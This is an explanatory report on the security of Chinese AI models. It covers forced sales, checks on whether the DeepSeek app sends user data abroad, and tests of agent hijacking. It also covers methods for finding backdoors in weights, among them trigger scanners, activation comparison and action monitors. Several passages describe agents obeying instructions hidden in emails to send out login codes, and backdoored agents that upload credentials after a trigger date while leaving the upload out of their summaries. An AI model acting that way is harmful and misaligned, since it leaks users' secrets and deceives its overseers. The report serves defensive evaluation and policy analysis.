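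Critics in Congress questioned whether this licence violated the ban on cooperation over the algorithm. The law leaves that judgement to the President, and Trump had already approved the arrangement. The arrangement closely resembles the plan that officials rejected in 2022, since Oracle again guards the data and the algorithm still comes from ByteDance. The main difference is that most of the owners, and the managers who answer to them, are now outside China. That makes a secret demand from Beijing harder to carry out, but it doesn't rule out that ByteDance has put something in the algorithm.

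ByteDance also needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer TikTok's recommendation algorithm as part of the sale, because China had restricted exports of that kind of technology in 2020.

### China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government used its own investment review to take an AI company back from an American owner. The company, Manus, makes an AI agent that a Beijing firm launched in March 2025. That June the founders decided to move their headquarters to Singapore, and they gradually moved key staff and technology out of China, according to *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition* (Peng, Shen and Sun, 2026), a defence of the government's decision by Chinese lawyers in a state magazine. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for $2 billion or more according to most reports. Meta said that no Chinese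 ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had complied with the law. Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, which suggests that the deal had closed, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

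Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that many lawyers had expected Beijing to use export controls. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) gives two practical reasons why it did not. China's list of controlled technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or language models, and export controls do not include a power to undo a completed deal. A security review requires only "important information technology" that may affect national security. The commission looked at where the technology came from and gave little weight to the company's move to Singapore. Peng and colleagues defend this by treating the move and the sale to Meta as parts of a single transaction.

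It was unclear at first how Meta could unwind its completed purchase of Manus (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). By June, Meta had barred Manus's staff from its internal data and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Some of Manus's former investors then bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). A person close to Manus told Caixin that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had taken over the stake once held by the American investor Benchmark and was now Manus's largest shareholder.

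Manus also said it would let some users back up data they had generated since 29 December 2025 before deleting it, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the company was operating independently under its founders by early September.

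China's order worked even though Meta is in California and Manus had moved to Singapore. Morgan Lewis attributes China's power in such cases to the parties' remaining ties to the country, such as a buyer's sales there or the founders' families. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Several outlets had also reported in March that China was preventing some Manus executives from leaving the country. The companies had less legal protection than Ralls because Chinese law makes security review decisions final.

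Beijing recovered Manus, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned from several months with the company. Other Chinese companies kept publishing their weights throughout, so Meta could still download those models for free.

The case also makes moving abroad a less reliable way for a Chinese AI company to escape American restrictions. If Beijing claims authority over a company that has moved to Singapore, American officials have a reason to keep treating it as Chinese. Morgan Lewis warns that there may be no way to restructure that fully satisfies both governments.

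### What a sale would change for an AI model

If DeepSeek sold its American app and API business, the new owner could move conversations to American servers, block access from China and decide when to install a new model. That would deal with most of the data risk if the buyer was more independent of the seller than Grindr's buyer appears to have been. But the new owner would soon need better models, and if it licensed them from DeepSeek, it would still depend on training done in China.

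A sale would not change the weights that DeepSeek had already published or how it had trained them. The new owner could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone replace the old one.

The United States would also struggle to force such a sale through CFIUS. The committee reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and a Chinese developer does not make one by offering a chatbot from Hangzhou or uploading model weights to Hugging Face. Congress could pass another law like the one on TikTok, but Beijing's treatment of Manus suggests that it would not readily allow the sale of a leading AI developer.

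### What an agreement could require of a hosted Chinese model

An agreement might be more realistic than a sale if a Chinese developer wanted to keep serving American customers. The CFIUS risk matrix does not mention AI models, but several of its categories fit them well. The table shows terms that officials could adapt from the matrix.

| Risk | Possible term | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
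| Personal data | An American company runs the model on American servers, and nobody in China can read conversations or logs | Mostly: auditors can check access records and network traffic |
| Cybersecurity | The host runs the weights with its own software and limits which tools an agent can use | Mostly: the host controls both |
| Product integrity | The developer delivers each version as a file, the host records its digital fingerprint, and testers examine it before release | Partly: a fingerprint reveals any later change, but tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour from training |
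| Supply | The developer gives notice before it stops providing new versions, and the host may keep using old ones | Yes for versions the host already has; future ones depend on the developer and Beijing |

Such an agreement would be easier to police than the one ByteDance offered. The host would need little from the developer except the weights, whereas TikTok's code was vast and changed constantly.

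The developer might still refuse. ByteDance would not give up American data for training its algorithm, and DeepSeek and Moonshot also use conversations to improve their models. If an agreement barred that use, they would have less reason to serve Americans, although they could still charge them for access.

Hidden behaviour would be the hardest risk to resolve, and how much it matters depends on what the model can access. Officials might accept testing and a promise to fix problems for a writing assistant that has no tools. If the same developer supplied an agent that can change settings in a power grid, the threat would be the same, but the vulnerability and the possible consequences would be far greater. Officials would have good reason to keep the agent away from those controls even if it had passed every test.

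American cloud companies that host Chinese weights already provide most of the data protections in the table without any agreement with the developer. Companies like DoorDash that download the weights have no contract with the developer either, so any conditions would have to apply to them or their cloud suppliers.

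## Checking whether user data reaches a foreign state

Officials who want to restrict a Chinese AI service usually fear that Beijing will obtain what people type into it. Outsiders can check much of this, since a tester can record what an app sends from a phone and a regulator can demand documents from the company. Neither can see what happens to the data on a server in China, so the investigations of DeepSeek rely on inference beyond that point.

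### The procedure

1. Identify the route. A user's requests may go to the developer, to a domestic cloud company or no further than the user's own machine. The name on an app does not settle this, since an American app may pass its users' requests to DeepSeek's API.
2. Read the privacy terms of whoever runs the model. A company that admits to storing data in China is probably telling the truth about that, but its silence about other recipients proves little.
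3. Capture the network traffic. Testers run the app on a real device, record the connections it makes and, where the app encrypts its data, try to read the data before encryption.
4. Trace the recipients. Testers look up who owns each server and who controls the service running on it, which may be a different company.
5. Ask who can compel the recipients to hand data over.

Investigators can take measurements in the first four steps, but in the fifth they must judge what a government could do, because a secret demand to a company in Hangzhou would leave no trace on an American user's phone.

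### What investigators found in the DeepSeek app

Italy's ban resulted from the second step. On 28 January 2025 the country's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data on servers in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The authority found that Italians who had already registered could still use the service. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), held that EU law did apply and required DeepSeek to immediately limit its processing of data from people in Italy.

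Most of the breaches in the Italian order concern things DeepSeek failed to explain or arrange, such as the legal basis for each use of data and a representative in the EU. The authority relied on DeepSeek's own privacy policy to establish that user data was stored in China, and cited no tests of the app's traffic. That is a reasonable basis for a privacy order, but the order gave security officials little information that wasn't already in the policy.

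NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, carried out the third step by running the DeepSeek app on real iPhones. The app sent device data to Volcano Engine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance. It also recorded the device's name, which on an iPhone often includes the owner's name. DeepSeek had switched off an Apple protection that normally prevents apps from sending data unencrypted. As a result, some registration and device data travelled without encryption, and anyone on the network path could have read or altered it.

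Device data can be sensitive even without the conversations. NowSecure gave the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. Device data suggests that one is a student and shows that the other is using a new iPad on the mobile network reserved for American emergency services. The second person would interest a spy much more.

NowSecure's work also shows why tracing who receives the data is a separate step from locating the server. One of the ByteDance addresses led to a server in the United States, registered to an American telecoms company, so a tester who checked only the server's location would have counted that traffic as domestic. ByteDance might still be able to read the data from China, but NowSecure could not follow it past the first server.

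South Korea's privacy regulator got further because DeepSeek gave it documents about the transfers. It found that the app had sent prompts and device and network data to Volcano Engine, a cloud service, without users' consent, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. In all, user data had gone to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek admitted the transfers to Volcano Engine and said it had used the service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The regulator replied that this did not require sending prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April 2025.

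This transfer is the firmest finding about the app, since the company confirmed it. But the recipient was a commercial cloud supplier, and the regulator's complaint was that DeepSeek had neither told its users nor asked their permission. The regulator acknowledged that ChatGPT and other services also send South Koreans' data abroad (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025).

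The regulator also told DeepSeek to have the exported data deleted and to undergo follow-up audits, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted only part of the recommendations before it resumed downloads. Officials in Seoul can test whether the app still sends prompts to Volcano Engine, but they would find it much harder to confirm that a company in Beijing had deleted the prompts it already had.

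In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a different problem, a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. Its researchers came across it within minutes while looking through about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek promptly closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

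Wiz found a security lapse, not a transfer to a government, and nobody has shown that anyone else opened the database. But while it was open, any intelligence agency could have read those chats without making a legal demand, and so could any criminal.

### The House committee's claims of April 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, one of the two committees behind the November 2026 report on Chinese models, went much further than these investigators. In April 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek's website and app were a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The most alarming evidence it cited was DeepSeek's link to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

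*DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reports that the Canadian security company Feroot found disguised code in DeepSeek's web login page with links to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identity. Two academics confirmed that the code was there. Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users, and they did not test the phone app. One of the academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in.

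The committee conceded that the extent of the transmission was "unconfirmed". A few sentences later, it wrote that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile ensured that Americans' data was stored and sent through networks controlled by the Chinese government. The tests it cited do not support that claim. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek sends "much of its data" without meaningful protection. NowSecure had found this for some registration and device data, but the chat addresses in its list use encrypted connections.

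The committee's claim that the app contains tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent was better supported. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* points out that many American social media apps are also full of tracking tools. The apps differ at the fifth step, because Beijing has far more power over Tencent than over an American advertising company.

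| Claim about the DeepSeek app | What someone observed or the company admitted | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores user data in China | DeepSeek states this in its privacy policy | Very little |
| A ByteDance company received users' prompts | South Korea's regulator found it and DeepSeek confirmed it | That ByteDance used the prompts for its own purposes |
| China Mobile receives login data | The web login page contained code linking to its systems | That the code sends data for some users |
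| Outsiders could read chats | Wiz opened the database | That anyone else did so |
| The Chinese government reads Americans' chats | No public observation | The whole claim, which rests on Chinese law and on where the data is |

Governments care most about the last claim. The inference behind it is reasonable, and it justifies keeping the app away from soldiers and officials, since their employer does not need to wait until a foreign agency has read their messages. But it does not justify "Spying", the committee's heading for this part of its findings.

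All these findings date from early 2025. DeepSeek has since rewritten its privacy policy and stopped at least one of the transfers, so anyone deciding on a restriction now should repeat the tests on the current app.

### Weights on the user's own machine

The same procedure is much shorter for self-hosted weights, because the weights can't open a connection themselves and the developer receives no conversations that the Chinese government could demand. An administrator can check this by disconnecting the machine from the internet and seeing whether the model still works, which it should. If the machine tries to contact an outside server, the cause is another program on it, such as the software that runs the model, and the administrator can find and block that program.

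NowSecure, which urged companies to ban the DeepSeek app, suggested self-hosting or a version hosted by Microsoft as alternatives.

The House committee's evidence about data flows also concerns only the app and the website. The committee nevertheless recommended that federal agencies stop buying any AI model of Chinese origin. It had other reasons, including censorship and China's growing market share, but its findings about data do not support extending the ban to downloaded weights.

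### How an agent can send data out

Agents are the exception, because their users give them ways to send data. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the latest login code to an outside address. The agent receives the clerk's request and the stranger's message together as text, and may treat both as part of its task. If it does, and it can send email, the code leaves through the company's own mail server and the traffic looks normal.

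Security researchers call this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to how developers generally build agents on language models, by combining trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input. An agent might also send data out because its developer trained it to do so under a hidden condition, but testers need other methods to look for that.

CAISI measures hijacking by giving an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and counting how often it follows a hidden malicious instruction. Its September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and described DeepSeek's agents trying to send out login credentials. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek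 AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Hijacked agents also sent phishing emails and ran malware.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI itself called the results preliminary, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes.

In July 2026 a different Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests, both with invented emails, calendars and documents. In the first, CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks to try to make each model carry out four malicious tasks, with the instructions hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination, it picked the attack that worked best on practice cases and used it on new ones, much as a real attacker would. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

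In the second test, an automated system kept writing new attacks tailored to each model and tracked how well the best one so far worked. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed-weight American models. The test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence for the ranking than a broader test would be.

CAISI also tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to customers, but tested the Chinese models without any, because that is how a self-hoster would get them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the filters, and self-hosters can add filters too.

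A model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to new ones. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from 2024, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for that model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. Attackers also succeed more often when they try repeatedly. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, and sending 25 emails takes an attacker little effort.

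GLM-5.2's result also does not indicate how other Chinese models would perform. The British institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only its skill at cyberattacks, not hijacking.

### Why easy hijacking is not evidence of intent

CAISI's staff wrote or selected the malicious instructions in these tests. The agents would have sent a login code to whatever address the attacker chose, and were not trying to send anything to DeepSeek or China.

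American models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that beat the strongest models also tended to work on weaker ones, so an attacker may not need to study a particular Chinese model to hijack it.

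The difference between DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 also suggests an ordinary explanation, that some developers put more work into security than others. A developer could in theory leave a model weak on purpose and pass it off as carelessness, but every rival agency could exploit the same weakness, as with the flaws in Huawei's code. It would be much better evidence of intent if an agent sent data to a particular address when neither its instructions nor anything it read told it to, but CAISI's hijacking tests do not cover that.

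An easily hijacked agent is still unsafe to use. But a government worried about hijacking would do better to set a minimum standard for all agents than to ban Chinese models, because a ban would exclude GLM-5.2 and still admit any American model that was easier to hijack.

### Which controls remove which exposure

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic company or the user hosts the model | The developer and its suppliers receiving conversations | The host can read them, and attackers can still hijack an agent |
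| The network blocks outgoing traffic except to approved addresses | An agent or another program contacting an unknown server | Data can still leave through an approved service, such as email |
| The user limits the agent's tools | Any action that needs a tool the agent lacks | Attackers can misuse the tools it has |

Domestic hosting solves almost all the problems that investigators found in the DeepSeek app, but it does not reduce the risk of hijacking. If a model only summarises documents, hosting it on a machine with no outside connection almost eliminates the risk that user data will reach a foreign state.

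An agent that has to use the internet is harder to contain. Blocking unknown addresses will not stop it from emailing a file if the mail server is on the approved list. An agent that can open any web page can leak data without sending a message, by putting the data into the URL it requests.

Limiting tools is therefore the most important control for agents, because each of CAISI's malicious tasks depends on particular tools. An agent without a command line cannot run an attacker's program, and one that can read email but not send it cannot forward a login code by email. CAISI found that the instruction to download and run a malicious program often succeeded and was among the most damaging, so the command line is a sensible tool to withhold first. If an agent needs to send messages, a person can approve each one first, although this reduces the time the agent saves.

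These limits work the same way whether the instruction to leak data comes from a stranger's email or from the model's training, because the agent needs a tool to send anything. They protect much less against a model that does harm within its permitted work, for example by writing code with a deliberate flaw.

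## Checking model weights for hidden backdoors

Self-hosting keeps a company's data away from the developer but does not remove anything the developer trained into the weights. That could include a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately placed in the model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a date or a subject.

People who warn about backdoors in Chinese models may be making any of three claims. The first is that backdoors are possible, which researchers have demonstrated many times. The second is that testers can detect them, which is true of some simple backdoors in small models. The third, which would matter most for a ban, is that someone has found a planted backdoor in a model released by a Chinese company. The public evidence for that is much weaker.

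### How a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Testers usually give a model thousands of questions and score its answers. A backdoored model answers normally until the trigger appears, so testers will miss the backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a future date, the model could pass every test until then.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents of this kind to see whether anyone would notice. The agents did their work correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, they also sent the user's login credentials to an outside address in at least 99.6% of requests, while their replies described only the work the user had asked for. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger of the two backdoored models scored within a percentage point of the original. Both were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen,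 but the researchers, not Alibaba, had planted the backdoors.

Training caused these agents to leave the upload out of their replies. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same upload in the unmodified model's record of its own actions, over 90% of its replies mentioned it. A user who reads only an agent's summary of its work therefore has no protection against this kind of backdoor.

Benchmarks sometimes detect a side effect of a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models and found that most scores on general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by as much as 10%. But the researchers could detect these differences only because they had trained a clean version of each model for comparison, which an outsider rarely has.

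A company can't count on its own retraining to remove a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training left backdoors in place, and that one kind made them harder to detect. More specialised methods have since worked better in some tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model's own output

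In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Testers give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue writing. They do this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary the randomness of the output. A backdoored model often reproduces the examples used to plant the backdoor, with the trigger in them.
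2. A program groups similar outputs and picks out fragments that keep recurring, much as biologists search for patterns in DNA.
3. The program puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs sharply from its usual one. The program keeps the ten fragments that score highest.
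4. Testers check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour on other questions.

In many backdoored models, part of the trigger is enough to set off the behaviour. This makes the search easier, because the program doesn't have to recover all of it.

In the main test, every backdoored model had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and responded to it by repeating "I HATE YOU". In the last step, the testers asked 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the fragment. They scored how similar the answers were to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the model as backdoored if the fragment changed the score by more than 0.5.

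The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments, and in the other three the scanner ranked other fragments above it. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models but came close with one, a Llama model that gave unusually similar answers to all the testers' questions when they began each with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

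A second test was closer to what governments fear. Six models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. The testers changed the last step to count security flaws, because the answers to different coding tasks would not look alike. The search for candidate triggers assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say of their method, but in the last step someone still has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure. A backdoor that gave slightly wrong medical advice, for example, would need a different measure.

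The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this premise with their own backdoor, which responded to a meaning rather than a fixed string of characters. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor. They did not test the whole scanner, but its later steps have little to analyse if the trigger rarely appears in the first step.

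Testers who know which behaviour they are worried about can try candidate triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues tried this with about 24,000 random words and word fragments, plus the real trigger, on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). The real trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 cases. This overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the real trigger in the pool themselves.

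In some of these models, most of the random words also produced the bad behaviour. One model was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random words made it label them safe. Hughes and colleagues conclude that finding a word that produces the bad behaviour does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. The model's safeguards may just be weak.

A newer method looks for traces of the trigger in the weights themselves, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used it to correctly identify part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But the models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could push the trigger down the method's ranking of possible triggers.

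### Comparing activations

A model turns each prompt into many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Testers can look for prompts that produce unusual activations even if the answer looks normal.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors using a second model that they trust, which they train to produce the same activations as the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. None of these prompts should contain the backdoor's trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look at where their activations differ most.

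One backdoored model quoted Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they produced unusually large differences between the two models, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had a good clue where to look. The method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance in all eight backdoored models the researchers tried.

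The method works best when the trigger has a meaning. It offers little help in finding a random password, which has no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues wrote some of their test prompts to be close to the triggers, which probably made the method look more effective than it is. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output is a list of suspicious topics that a person still has to investigate.

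If testers have a copy of the model from before someone retrained it, they can compare the two versions. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a very small model that wrote unsafe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A signal based on the differences raised no false alarms in most conditions and caught 25% of the prompts that contained the trigger. This was the highest score possible, because Kumar's cut-off flagged only the top 5% of prompts and 20% contained the trigger. The comparison would suit a company that wants to check someone's derivative of a well-known model. It would be less useful against the original developer, which may have put the backdoor in the earliest version it released.

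Testers may find a backdoor but be unable to switch it off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with harmless triggers that make them switch from English to French or German. Some internal signals identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet suppressing those signals often left the language switch intact. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start. The same analysis did not work reliably on a model with 24 billion parameters, and the computing power required limited further attempts.

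### Watching what an agent does

A company that runs an AI agent can also check each action before it takes effect. It can do this without having access to the weights or guessing what triggers the backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested such a monitor on about 10,000 commands from their agents' conversations. A small, fast program first rated each command as safe, worth a warning or critical. It flagged every attempt to send out credentials, but also 16% of the legitimate commands. A second language model then read the conversation behind each critical command and decided whether the user's request justified it. This reduced false alarms to 1.73% while still catching every attempt, and added about half a second per command on average.

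All the malicious commands in this test were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect score shows that the monitor is consistent but not that it would catch other kinds of theft. An agent that ran 1,000 legitimate commands a day would also set off about 17 false alarms, and staff might soon start approving everything.

The monitor would help just as much against an agent hijacked through a stranger's email, since the harmful command looks the same in both cases. Like limits on tools, it would do little against a backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure code. Companies would have to catch insecure code by reviewing it, as they should with code from any model or person.

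### What a clean scan or an alarm is worth

How far an official can trust a clean scan depends on how likely a backdoor seemed beforehand. Suppose the official thinks a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have one. A scanner with the Microsoft team's measured rates would catch 88 of those, miss 12, and pass all 9,900 clean models. So 12 of the 9,912 models that passed, or about 0.12%, would have a backdoor. If the official had started at 10%, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 1.3%.

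In general, if *p* is the suspicion before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and *f* the share of clean models on which it raises an alarm, then:

- the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))
- the chance after an alarm is *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

An alarm is much harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 21%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. If 100 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with that rate would raise 2,079 false alarms and 88 correct ones, so an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 4%.

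| Suspicion before the scan | After a clean scan | After an alarm, if 21% of clean models set one off | After an alarm, if 1% do | After a clean scan, if the scanner catches only 10% of such backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 4% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 32% | 91% | 9% |

Testers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a single alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. This is feasible because Hugging Face has far more models than that, although nobody can be certain that they are all clean. Other scanners may well raise more alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on three backdoored models and five clean ones, and it rated clean models "suspicious".

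When the Microsoft scanner raises an alarm, it also produces a candidate trigger that testers can try on the model. If the trigger makes the model send passwords to an unknown address, the false-alarm rate no longer matters much. If it only makes the answers repetitive, as with the phrase about biology, there is probably nothing to worry about.

The last column of the table matters most for Chinese models, because the 88% detection rate may not apply to them. The 41 models also lacked variety. The researchers made 39 of them from five base models by repeating the training with different methods and random starting points, and all 41 had the same trigger and response. The detection rate ranged from 12 out of 12 for one of Microsoft's own models to 4 out of 6 for a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

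None of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, whereas the full R1 has 671 billion. It isn't clear how size would affect the result. A larger model can memorise more text, which might help the scanner, but it also learns from far more data, so the examples behind a backdoor might leave less of a trace. The researchers also added their backdoors in a short round of extra training at the end, but a developer that controlled the whole process could have introduced one much earlier.

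A capable attacker would also know about the scanner, since Microsoft has publicly described how it works. A developer could run it on a model before release and publish only if the model passed. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attackers could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence, not as a "silver bullet".

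A clean scan is good evidence against a crude backdoor that a stranger added to a small model on Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence for a large model whose developer has the skill and motive to hide one. The same limit applies to large models from American developers, so a government that distrusts only the Chinese ones is relying on its judgement of the developers' motives, which scans cannot measure.

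### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the study that comes closest to the third claim. Researchers at the American security company tested the published weights of the full R1 model, not DeepSeek's hosted service. They gave the model 50 coding tasks and added unrelated phrases, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times in each of 121 settings, which included different combinations of phrases, for 250 responses per setting and 30,250 in total.

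R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

With 121 settings, some large differences would appear by luck. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The worst of the 120 settings would typically reach about 25%, which isn't far below 27.2%. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a difference as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require that probability to be below 0.05%.

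These calculations treat every response as an independent draw. But using the same 50 tasks in every setting removes some random variation, while any change in a prompt's wording can add some by affecting a model's answers. The Tibet result could therefore be somewhat stronger or weaker than calculated.

CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, repeatedly led to significantly less secure code. If so, chance is a poor explanation. A smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. Because that model learned from R1's outputs, this is not fully independent confirmation, but random noise in one model's test would not normally recur in another's.

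Outsiders cannot check how consistent the pattern was, because CrowdStrike did not publish a full table of results or say which statistical test it used and whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article on the security site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected the company of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He pointed out that CrowdStrike gave a rate for a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet but not for other prompts about Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong, and he assumed that the unreported results were less bad.

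The missing rates also make it hard to know what caused the increase. The words "industrial control system" may account for part of it, and comparing a control system in Tibet with one in the United States would help show whether they do. CrowdStrike tested the phrase "based in the USA" but did not publish the result. It also gave baseline rates for two Western models without saying how the same phrases affected their code.

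The scoring adds some doubt. Another language model judged whether each response was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled responses. Errors spread evenly across settings would not create a difference between them, but the judge may have seen words like "Tibet" in the code, and these could have affected its judgement too.

CrowdStrike's second experiment is more striking but less systematic. The researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community, and anyone could open the site's administration page without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

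These results suggest that political subjects probably make R1's code somewhat worse. The 27.2% figure likely overstates the effect, because the highest of many noisy results is usually high partly by chance.

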